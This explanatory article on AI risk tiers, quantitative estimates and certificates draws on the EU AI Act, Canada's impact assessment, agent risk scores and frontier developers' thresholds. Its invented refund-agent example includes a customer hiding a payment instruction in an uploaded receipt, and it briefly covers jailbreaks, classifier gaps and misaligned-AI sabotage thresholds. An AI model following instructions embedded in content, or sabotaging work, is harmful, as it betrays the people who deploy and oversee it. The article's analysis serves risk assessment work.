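# Heuristic risk tiers, quantitative risk estimates and safety certificates for AI systems

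## What a risk tier, a risk estimate and a safety certificate each claim

Risk assessment for AI systems means finding out what harm a system could do, how likely that harm is, and how bad it would be. Assessors usually report the results in one of three forms. A risk tier is one of a few ordered categories, such as low, medium and high. Someone assigns it by rule or judgement, and it determines how much review or protection a system gets. A quantitative risk estimate is a probability or frequency of a stated harm over a stated period, with its uncertainty. A safety certificate is a statement by an identified assessor that a defined object meets defined requirements, within a given scope and period.

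People who have a risk tier, a risk estimate or a safety certificate often want one of the others. For example, a company rates its system "high risk", and then the board asks how high the risk is, or a customer asks for a certificate. Both requests are reasonable, but they require evidence that the rating did not.

An invented example will make the differences concrete here and in later sections. A software vendor has built an AI agent (a language model connected to tools that let it act) and a retailer uses it to deal with refund requests. The agent handles 200,000 requests a year and may pay out up to $500 on a request without human approval. A "wrongful payment" is a refund that the retailer's written policy did not allow. Here is one invented sentence about the agent in each form:

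- Tier: "The refund agent is in the high tier."
- Estimate: "The refund agent makes at most 20 wrongful payments a year, with 95% confidence."
- Certificate: "Version 3.1 of the refund agent met standard S, assessed by body B, valid until date D."

All of these could be true of the same agent on the same day, and none of them follows from the others.

| | Risk tier | Quantitative risk estimate | Safety certificate |
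|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Usually the company that builds or deploys the system | Any analyst with data or access to experts | A named assessor; in strict usage, an independent one |
| What it covers | A model or a deployed system | A stated harm from a system in use | Whatever the scope names: a product version, a process, an organisation |
| Evidence behind it | Often a checklist of design features and permissions | Counted failures, or structured expert judgement | Tests, inspections and audits against written requirements |
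| What would prove it wrong | A misapplied rule | Many more failures than the estimate allows | A requirement that the object did not meet |
| When it lapses | When the system or its surroundings change; seldom on a fixed date | When the stated period ends or the conditions of use change | On its end date, or earlier if the issuer suspends or withdraws it |

### Risk

The standard definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which draws many of its examples from nuclear power. They wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? They defined risk as the complete list of answers, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does.

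For the refund agent, the list might start with the agent misreading a receipt and refunding a customer who missed the return deadline. A more serious entry is that a customer hides an instruction to pay $500 in an uploaded receipt, and the agent follows it. Worse still, that customer posts the trick on a forum and thousands of people use it over a weekend.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk also includes how likely that danger is to cause actual loss, given the safeguards in place. The agent's authority to pay is a hazard. At $500 for each of 200,000 requests, it could pay out $100 million a year, though nobody expects to lose that much. A filter that catches forged receipts lowers the risk without changing the agent's authority to pay.

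A common shortcut multiplies the probability by the damage to get an expected loss in units such as euros per year, as TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* explains. Kaplan and Garrick thought the shortcut misleading, and some invented figures show why. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 wrongful payments a year averaging $10, which costs $10,000 a year. Now suppose instead that each year brings a 1% chance of the forum scenario, with 2,000 payments of $500, or $1 million in total. The average cost is again $10,000 a year, but the retailer can treat the first loss as a running expense, while the second might bankrupt a small business. Because the expected loss doesn't show this difference, Kaplan and Garrick preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. They drew it as a curve that gives, for each size of damage, the probability of losing at least that much.

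One objection to any such list is that it is never complete. One response has been to add a category called "other" and estimate its probability from the fact that no event outside the listed categories has happened so far. This works fairly well for an industry with decades of operating records, but for an AI agent deployed three months ago, the absence of such events is weak evidence.

### The tier as a rank

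*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes tiers as categories of expected harm, each with a response fixed in advance. On this account, someone first works out the scenarios, and all those whose expected harm falls between the same two cut-offs get the same label. In the memo's illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both count as acceptable, so a reader who sees only that label cannot tell which risk it describes.

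Many risk tiers were never based on a quantitative estimate. When risk can't be quantified, Caputo and colleagues fall back on representative scenarios, and when those fail too, on the model's capabilities. Companies that sort business software into tiers often use a heuristic, an easy-to-apply rule that helps with sorting but that nobody has checked against observed harm.

The rule for AI agents in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) is a good example. A scorer rates the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve features, such as its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and whether anyone can undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the high tier. An agent with "full transaction execution authority" scores a 3 on the feature that covers authority to act. The refund agent pays customers without asking anyone, so on a plain reading it belongs in the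 high tier. The scorer can reach that result from a description of the agent and its permissions, without knowing whether it has ever made a wrongful payment.

The rule still leaves room for disagreement. Liu and colleagues use it to rate a typical transaction agent as medium because they score its authority to act as 1, the level for read-only or advisory agents. That score seems inconsistent with their definition of the category, which is based on the ability to execute financial actions. They name subjective scoring as a main limitation of the framework.

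Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, found a related problem without any human scorers. They rated 13 open-source agents with a formula that produces a score out of 100 and a label, then rated them again with a second formula that used different weights. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73 on a scale where 1 means identical order, but the labels matched for only six of the 13 agents (46%). Changing the formula therefore affected the labels more than the order. They recommend using their score to decide which agents to review first, and warn against treating it as a safety certificate.

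Tiers form what Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called an ordinal scale, which gives only an order, as a scale of mineral hardness does. A company could renumber its tiers from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 5, 40 and lose no information, because the order stays the same. The distance between two tiers therefore has no meaning, and sums or averages of tier numbers can mislead. Counts and dollar amounts are on ratio scales, which have a true zero and meaningful ratios, so 20 wrongful payments are twice as many as 10, and zero means none. Statisticians dispute parts of this scheme, and *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson) criticises its use in designing statistical software. The contrast between a label and a count holds however that dispute is resolved.

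Someone could show that "high" is the wrong tier by finding that the scorer misread the rule or got a fact about the agent wrong. The number of wrongful payments in a year does not settle the matter, because "high" is compatible with both none and 2,000.

A tier usually has no end date either. Liu and colleagues call their result a static snapshot and tell users to score the agent again when its capabilities, tools or deployment context change. Caputo and colleagues also include changes outside the system, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. An agent's risk can therefore rise above its tier even if neither the vendor nor the retailer has changed the agent.

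### The estimate as a quantity

A qualitative assessment yields adjectives, as Paté-Cornell (2025) puts it in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, while a quantitative one computes both the probability and the consequences of failure. The invented estimate for the refund agent contains two different kinds of number. "20 wrongful payments a year" is a frequency, which a person could in principle count. At 200,000 requests a year, it equals one request in 10,000. "95%" is the analyst's confidence that the true frequency is no higher than 20 a year.

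Kaplan and Garrick insisted on this separation. They reserved "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. In their fullest statement of risk, which has the same form as the refund sentence, the analyst is 90% confident that damage of a given size or worse occurs no more often than a stated frequency. Because probability in this sense depends on what the analyst knows, two analysts with different evidence can honestly give different figures for the same agent.

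The sentence also covers only one kind of harm. With the $500 limit working, 20 wrongful payments cost the retailer at most $10,000. But the estimate leaves out refunds the agent wrongly refuses and customer addresses it gives to strangers, each of which would need its own estimate.

A risk estimate can be measured from counts of failures and opportunities to fail, for instance in an audit of several thousand past refunds, or elicited from experts through structured judgement. Both kinds can be worded the same way, so a careful reader checks which one is being reported.

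In both cases the claim is about the system in use, including its customers and surroundings. The largest AI developers have safety frameworks that set thresholds for what a model can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that capability is only the source of the risk, and that it leaves out who would misuse the model, against whom, and how the harm would occur. For the refund agent, a laboratory test may show that hidden text fools the underlying model one time in 50, but the number of wrongful payments in a year also depends on how many customers try it and on what the payment system checks afterwards.

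An estimate is valuable in large part because it can be publicly shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues observe that a forecast of "significantly" more harm is very hard to refute, whereas a forecast of ten times more harm can be checked against the records. The limit of 20 wrongful payments a year applies to the average, so a single year can exceed it without refuting the estimate. If the true average were exactly 20 and the errors were independent, about one year in six would still bring 25 or more. Forty or more would occur less than once in 10,000 years, so a count of 40 would refute the estimate, or at least show that conditions had changed. This check depends on someone finding the wrongful payments. If the retailer never audits its refunds, the count will be low however many the agent makes.

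### The certificate as a finding about requirements

A certificate claims that a system meets specified requirements; it does not measure risk. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), calls the activity of showing this "conformity assessment" and defines a specified requirement as any need or expectation that someone has stated, in general terms or in detail. What the invented certificate claims therefore depends on standard S, which might require fewer than one wrongful payment in 10,000 requests, or only that the retailer keep logs and name a responsible manager. The certificate would read the same in both cases, but only in the first would the retailer learn anything from it about how often the agent pays out wrongly.

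The object can be almost anything, such as a product, process, service, person or organisation. If body B examined how the vendor manages its projects, B's certificate covers the vendor's project management, not the agent.

ISO/IEC also distinguish assessments by who carries them out:

- In a first-party assessment the provider checks its own object. If the vendor tests the refund agent and states that it meets standard S, that statement is a declaration. Hiring a consultant changes nothing as long as the consultant acts for the vendor and under its control.
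- In a second-party assessment someone with a user's interest does the checking, such as the retailer before it buys. Regulators that protect consumers fall here too, which may surprise people who think of them as neutral outsiders. The vocabulary has no special word for the resulting statement.
- In a third-party assessment the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. Only a statement from this kind of assessor is a certification.

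People use the word "certificate" more loosely in everyday speech, and a vendor may well apply it to its own declaration. A reader learns little from the words "assessed by body B" without knowing which of these positions B occupies.

Refuting the certificate requires showing that version 3.1 did not meet standard S when B assessed it. A wrongful payment the following week would not refute it unless the standard ruled such payments out. A retailer that loses money cannot rely on the certificate alone in court, since ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or other legal guarantee.

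Unlike a tier, a certificate has an end date, and its issuer can suspend it before then. *Suspension*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives the ISO/IEC definition: a temporary restriction of the statement by the body that issued it, for all or part of its scope, for example because the object no longer meets the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, certificates under the EU's AI Act last at most five years for AI systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products already under EU product law, and four years for the sensitive uses in Annex III. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems.

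Suppose the vendor replaces the assessed version with version 3.2 a month after the assessment. The four-year certificate does not expire until date D, but unless B's rules extend it to later versions, it covers only the old version, which no longer handles refunds.

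## Assigning a tier to decide how much review a system gets

An organisation with hundreds of AI systems can't examine all of them closely, so it needs a quick way to decide which to review first and how thoroughly. The four main methods are to look up the system's use in a list, add up the answers to a questionnaire, score the features of an agent, and rely on a single stand-in for danger, such as the amount of computing used to train a model.

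### Lists of uses

The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. The Act bans nine practices as unacceptable risks, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. For limited-risk systems, it requires openness with people, such as telling them that they are talking to a chatbot. It sets no specific requirements for systems with minimal or no risk, such as spam filters.

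Most of the law concerns high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, control data quality and arrange human oversight, and they must complete a conformity assessment under Article 43 before attaching the CE marking. The amended text of Article 6, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk.

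The product route covers a system that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws in Annex I. It applies only if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Under the 2026 amendment, software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The other route depends on Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. The Commission's examples include scoring exams, sorting CVs, and credit scoring that could deny someone a loan.

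A provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk level by its own judgement. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a human has already finished;
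- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing the human assessment;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A tool that converts job applications to a single layout would probably qualify, while a tool that ranks the applicants would not. Any Annex III system that profiles people stays high-risk whatever its task. The provider must write down its reasoning before it sells the system and give it to the authorities if they ask, but it doesn't need outside approval first.

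A system's category follows from its "intended purpose", so it depends largely on how the provider describes the product. According to *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the provider is responsible for stating that purpose clearly and unambiguously. Under Article 3, the description includes sales material, so a brochure that promotes a general chatbot for screening job applicants could make the chatbot high-risk.

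The categories in the legal text are separate checks, and a system can meet several at once, although the pyramid suggests that each system sits on one level. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk because it is used in hiring, and its provider must also make sure that applicants know they are talking to a machine. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems reflects this structure. It has three separately named exceptions: high-risk systems, systems that fall under Article 5 (the bans) and systems that fall under Article 50 (transparency).

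The categories also don't rank systems by danger. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so an autonomous weapon has no tier, while a CV-sorting tool is high-risk. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but people can check whether a system's use is on the list without estimating either.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates on which several of these rules start to apply. The two institutions signed it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. That was six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

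| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, with a short extension for some existing content generators | 2 August 2026 |
| Ninth ban, on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
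| High-risk systems in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

One reason for the postponement was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the amendment as mostly cosmetic, arguing that it gave legislators more time but left in place what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. A provider can know that its system is high-risk and still have no high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

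### The refund agent under the AI Act

Suppose the retailer in the invented example sells in the EU, and the vendor wants to know which tier its refund agent belongs in. The vendor first checks Article 5, which does not ban deciding on refunds. It then checks the product route, which does not apply because the agent is neither a product under the Annex I laws nor a safety component of one.

The closest entry in Annex III is access to essential private and public services, which includes credit scoring. Refunding a pair of shoes doesn't fall under that entry, so the agent is not high-risk and the vendor doesn't need the Article 6(3) exemption. The last check is transparency. The agent deals with customers directly, so they must be able to tell that it is an AI system.

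Liu and colleagues' twelve-feature rule put the same agent in the high tier. Both classifications can be right because the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, while the rule gives weight to an agent's authority over financial transactions. The retailer has reason to worry about that authority, since a wrongful payment mostly costs it money. It would be misreading the Act if it took "not high-risk" to mean "unlikely to lose money".

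The legal answer could change if the vendor adds a feature that lets the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, because that looks much more like credit scoring. Judging a customer's finances automatically would also normally count as profiling, and the exemption does not cover profiling.

### Scored questionnaires

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire instead of a list. A department must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* before it starts using an automated decision system. This requirement covers both systems that make administrative decisions and systems that only assist an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover a private retailer's refund agent.

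The current scoring rule has four steps:

1. The department answers 65 risk questions about the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. The weighted answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.
2. It answers 41 questions about consultation and safeguards, which give a mitigation score of at most 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
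4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, falls into one of four bands, and the band is the impact level.

For example, a hypothetical project with a raw score of 95, or 56%, is at Level III without the deduction. If it earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the deduction lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. With 61 points it gets no deduction, the same as a project with no safeguards.

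The level then determines the review. The peer-review column below follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The last two columns come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision on each case | Approval to operate |
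|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None needed |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None needed |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, with separate reports | A human | Treasury Board |

Moving from Level II to Level III adds the most cost, because at Level III and above a human has to make every final decision. In the invented project, a single mitigation point could determine whether the department needs staff to make those decisions.

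The scoring weights are policy choices and deserve some suspicion. Questions about data can contribute up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52, so a system that handles sensitive records but does little with them can score as high as one that affects people's lives. A score of 60% also does not mean twice the risk of 30%.

When the department doesn't know an answer, the instructions are to select the option with the lowest score. A department that knows little about a system it bought from a vendor can therefore end up with a lower level than one that investigated the same system thoroughly.

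The scheme has some protection against this. The department has to complete the questionnaire again before launch, when it has a finished system to describe. At Level II and above, expert reviewers first check the answers against the documentation. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they stop until the department has dealt with them. But a system wrongly placed in Level I never reaches a reviewer, so this check misses the mistaken low scores that would matter most.

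Published results let outsiders do some checking. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning tool for managing the employment insurance workload. The tool had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it in Level I with no peer review.

That result comes from an older version of the questionnaire, and scores from different versions can't be compared directly. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The team that maintains the tool calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

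### Attribute scores for agents

The Canadian questionnaire is for government decisions. For agents that use tools, security researchers have proposed scores that depend mainly on what the agent is able to do. AgentRiskBOM, by Dutta and Moharir, is one of these. Its name comes from the bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a piece of software, and it adds an inventory of the agent's powers. The score uses six inputs, and the refund agent would supply something for each:

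- **Autonomy.** It pays up to $500 without approval.
- **The riskiest tool it can use.** It can send money.
- **Data sensitivity.** It sees names, addresses and purchases.
- **External exposure.** Strangers send it messages and upload receipts.
- **Memory.** It may or may not keep information between requests.
- **Governance weakness.** This rises if, for example, risky tools lack approval steps, nobody keeps logs, or the agent has no emergency stop.

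None of the six is a failure rate. If the retailer required a human to approve payments above $100, the score should fall, even if the agent misread as many receipts as before.

Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents, including coding assistants and systems that search documents. The mean score was 53.5 out of 100. AutoGPT, an agent that can pursue a goal over many steps, scored highest at 71.0 because it combined high autonomy with powerful tools and access to internal data. It was the only agent in the High band, and none were in the Low or Critical bands.

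Dutta and Moharir also plotted the 13 agents by autonomy and tool risk, and seven fell in the quadrant where both were high. A security team that reviews every agent in this quadrant would examine seven, while a team that reviews every agent labelled High would examine one. Both teams would be using AgentRiskBOM as intended, to set review priorities.

The inventory may be more useful than the score for noticing when a tier is out of date. In a test, Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the agents' records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. Their software found all 33 and identified the type of each. But it compares declared fields, so it would miss a new payment tool that the vendor forgot to declare.

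They also scored how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from each agent's records. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 and document-search agents 21.0. Such poor records make it harder to move from a tier to a measured estimate, because an auditor can't count failures that left no record.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a different score for agents in financial institutions. It combines impact (1 to 10), autonomy (1 to 5) and a total for the agent's tools, with each tool weighted by how much damage it could do. Under a simple sum, an agent with thirty harmless read-only tools can outrank an agent with one tool that moves money. They designed the score to avoid this, and in their formula the number of tools alone can never raise the tier.

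The refund agent scores a 4 on their autonomy scale if requests above $500 go to a person and nobody reviews the routine ones. Its impact is harder to score. A 5 means the agent makes recommendations to a human who decides, and a 10 means it can act directly on a trading system or credit engine without human confirmation. An agent that makes small payments on its own falls somewhere in between, and a manager could defend a 6 or an 8. Narayanan and Nagaraj have the business owner assign the number and the chief risk officer (or a delegate) countersign it. This establishes who is responsible for the choice, but another institution could still choose a different number.

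An agent's tier determines how much testing it needs. An agent in the top tier must pass tests against hidden malicious instructions and tests of extreme inputs to its tools, and its owner must collect at least 500 samples of its reasoning. An agent in Tier 3 needs only a check on the distribution of its outputs.

### Training compute as a proxy

A list of uses doesn't work well for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't know everything that customers will build with it. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for these models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

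A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, the same model comes to 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, though the two versions would probably behave similarly.

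Compute is attractive as a proxy because developers know it early and can check it afterwards, and because more of it has usually meant a more capable model. But capability also depends on a model's design and the quality of its training, so a model below the threshold can outperform one above it. Harm also depends on who uses the model and for what. The rules account for some of this by letting a developer argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite crossing the threshold, and by letting the Commission designate models on other criteria or change the threshold.

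If the vendor built the refund agent on a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the extra duties would fall on the model's developer. The agent's classification under the Act and its rate of wrongful payments would stay the same.

### How often classifications agree

Tiers divide review fairly only if similar systems get similar tiers. When Dutta and Moharir switched formulas, the order of their agents stayed fairly similar (a correlation of 0.73), but only 46% of the labels stayed the same. This does not test human judgement.

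The second figure is weak evidence of agreement. Under the main formula, 12 of the 13 agents fell in two of the five bands, Moderate and Elevated, so choosing between those two labels at random for each agent would match the formula on six of the 13 on average, which is also 46%. Random guessing would not have reproduced the order, so the scores do contain information about which agents are riskier on these criteria. The problem seems to be the cut-offs between bands, which Dutta and Moharir recommend calibrating with security practitioners and evidence from deployment. Both figures are rough, because they come from only 13 agents.

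Using a list of uses to assign a tier requires no arithmetic, but people can interpret the list differently. The AI Act's drafters expected this and gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, more than three months late.

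The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national authorities to follow them. Two providers with similar products could still reach opposite conclusions in good faith about whether the Article 6(3) exemption applies. Each keeps its reasoning on file until an authority asks for it, so the inconsistency might go unnoticed for years.

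### Whether a cheap rule is good enough

Heuristics are useful partly because reviewers can apply them before launch, when there are no failures to count. Reviewers still have to decide at that point whether the system gets an afternoon's review or three months of it, and with a rule based on the system's permissions or use, they can decide that day.

The costs of the two possible mistakes also differ. As an invented example, suppose a full review costs $20,000, a harmful system that goes undetected costs $1 million, and a review always catches the problem. Reviewing a system is then worthwhile if its chance of being harmful exceeds $20,000 / $1,000,000, or 2%. If reviews catch only half of the problems, the break-even point rises to 4%. With figures like these, a rule could send dozens of harmless systems to review for every harmful one and still pay for itself.

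This argument, however, depends on a probability that a heuristic tier doesn't supply. A company that has never estimated how many of its "high" systems are harmful can't tell whether its cut-off is sensible. Reviews also take up scarce experts' time. The Canadian guide suggests allowing one to three months for a peer review, and a rule that flags seven of 13 systems doesn't shorten the queue much.

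Legal scholars have a more basic objection to the AI Act: its categories aren't based on an evidence-based weighing of risks and benefits. The Act has sensible criteria for adding uses to Annex III, such as how many people a system could affect and whether it has already caused harm. But the legislators never explained how they used such criteria to choose the original list. When the Commission proposed the Act, it acknowledged that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce.

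The Commission must consider a use's benefits when it adds that use to the high-risk list, but a provider can't avoid the high-risk level by showing that its system does more good than harm. EU law on medical devices is more flexible, since a manufacturer can justify some risks by the benefit to patients. This flexibility could matter for a diagnostic system that is more accurate than its rivals but whose reasoning nobody can follow.

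These criticisms have merit, but a list lets providers know fairly early which duties to expect, an advantage that case-by-case weighing would lose. If every provider had to show the balance of risks and benefits for its own system, many would have to do so without any evidence from use. Providers would also be producing the assessments themselves, although they have the most to gain from a favourable result.

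In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues argue that the categories in a draft of the Act treat risk as a fixed property of a type of product, which can make the rules too strict for some applications and too lenient for others. They propose grading systems more finely by assessing real-world scenarios with a method that climate scientists use. An assessor looks at the source of harm (hazard), who or what it could reach (exposure), how badly they would suffer (vulnerability), what people have done to control it (response), and how these four factors interact.

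A company might use a CV-sorting tool to fill three posts, with a recruiter still reading every application. An employment agency might use the same tool to reject 100,000 applicants a year without anyone reading their applications. Both uses are on the Annex III list, but they would differ sharply in exposure and response in a scenario assessment.

Novelli and colleagues add a proportionality test. The assessor weighs the values the system harms or serves against the burden the legal category would place on those same values. If the burden is grossly disproportionate in that scenario, the category is too strict for it. They think the test could be used when a company wants to dispute a high-risk classification, and in the risk management that the Act requires of high-risk systems.

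The approach is more informative than a list, but it takes more work because someone has to find out how each customer uses the tool. The weights in the proportionality test are also still judgements, so assessors can disagree about them. A company with several hundred agents would find it hard to justify doing this for all of them. It could use a quick score to pick out the twenty or so that warrant it, provided it also examines a few low-scoring agents at random to see what the score misses.

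## Reading the capability thresholds and risk ratings of frontier AI developers

A quick score suits a company with several hundred agents, most of which can do little damage. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have only a few models to review, but they worry that one could help someone kill thousands of people. They choose a model's safeguards using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger predetermined safeguards when a model reaches them or when the developer cannot rule out that it has. Some developers also rate the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, usually in words such as "low".

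### From a test to a safeguard

Anthropic publishes both capability thresholds and risk ratings. One threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

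Evaluators can't let students try to build a weapon, so they use substitute tests. To check Claude Mythos 5.1 against a higher threshold, for new kinds of weapon, Anthropic used automated tasks and sessions in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The outside reviewer MCNAIR found that this conclusion rested mostly on the human-run sessions, where models fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Whether a model that fails these tests would also fail to help a real attacker remains a matter of judgement.

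The phrase "cannot rule out" matters most when the results are close. Suppose a developer decides that a model able to complete 80% of a set of tasks is dangerous, and a new model completes 35 out of 50, or 70%. With so few tasks, the model's true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 82%. A developer that acts only on proof that the model has reached the threshold would add no safeguards, while one that acts whenever it can't rule this out would add them. If the model also scored 70% on 500 tasks, the range would shrink to about 66% to 74%, and the developer could rule the threshold out. Under the second rule, a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has to test the model on more tasks.

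Anthropic followed the second rule in May 2025. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for known weapons, so it activated a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) as a precaution. Anthropic says these include classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time and stronger classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards. Others protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

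Safeguards triggered by a capability threshold can still leave some traffic unprotected. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its blocking classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search the exchanges, and staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither its own teams nor planned attack exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But for those eleven months, it was wrong to read "ASL-3 protections are active" as covering all of Anthropic's traffic.

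### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a model that crossed certain thresholds had to move up to the next safety level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the escalating levels but kept the thresholds and the ASL-3 protections. At the higher thresholds, Anthropic now recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its safeguards contain the risk.

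Anthropic's reason is that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. This seems honest, but Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers can have very different ideas of a good argument. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

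The table shows the four thresholds in the wording of version 3.4, next to the ratings from the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first report under the new policy.

| Threat | What crosses the threshold | Risk rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Very low but not negligible |
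| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Standing in for scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Enough access, trust and autonomy to make sabotage with catastrophic consequences plausible | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development (R&D) | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Very low |

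The middle column describes what a model can do and how people use it, while the last describes the risk that remains after safeguards. A higher capability level does not always come with a higher risk rating. In February Anthropic had its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, under ASL-3 protections because of the risk from known weapons, and rated that risk "very low but not negligible". It judged the same model to be below the level of concern for novel weapons, yet gave that risk the higher rating. One likely reason is that Anthropic had in mind novel weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. It also called the threat "inherently uncertain".

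The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the company's models as meeting the lower weapons threshold but states significant uncertainty about the actual risk. Anthropic doesn't expect an attack, though a reader who hears only that a model has "crossed the threshold" might assume it does.

Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each one. An outside review is required only if a report both covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees parts of Anthropic's governance, can request a review in other cases, but it had not done so for the August report.

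### What "very low" and "low" mean

Anthropic's Risk Reports give their ratings in words, although its policy page describes the reports as documents that "quantify risk" (Anthropic, 2026). The summary table in the February report gives no probability for any rating, and neither do the headings that set out the misalignment argument in the August report.

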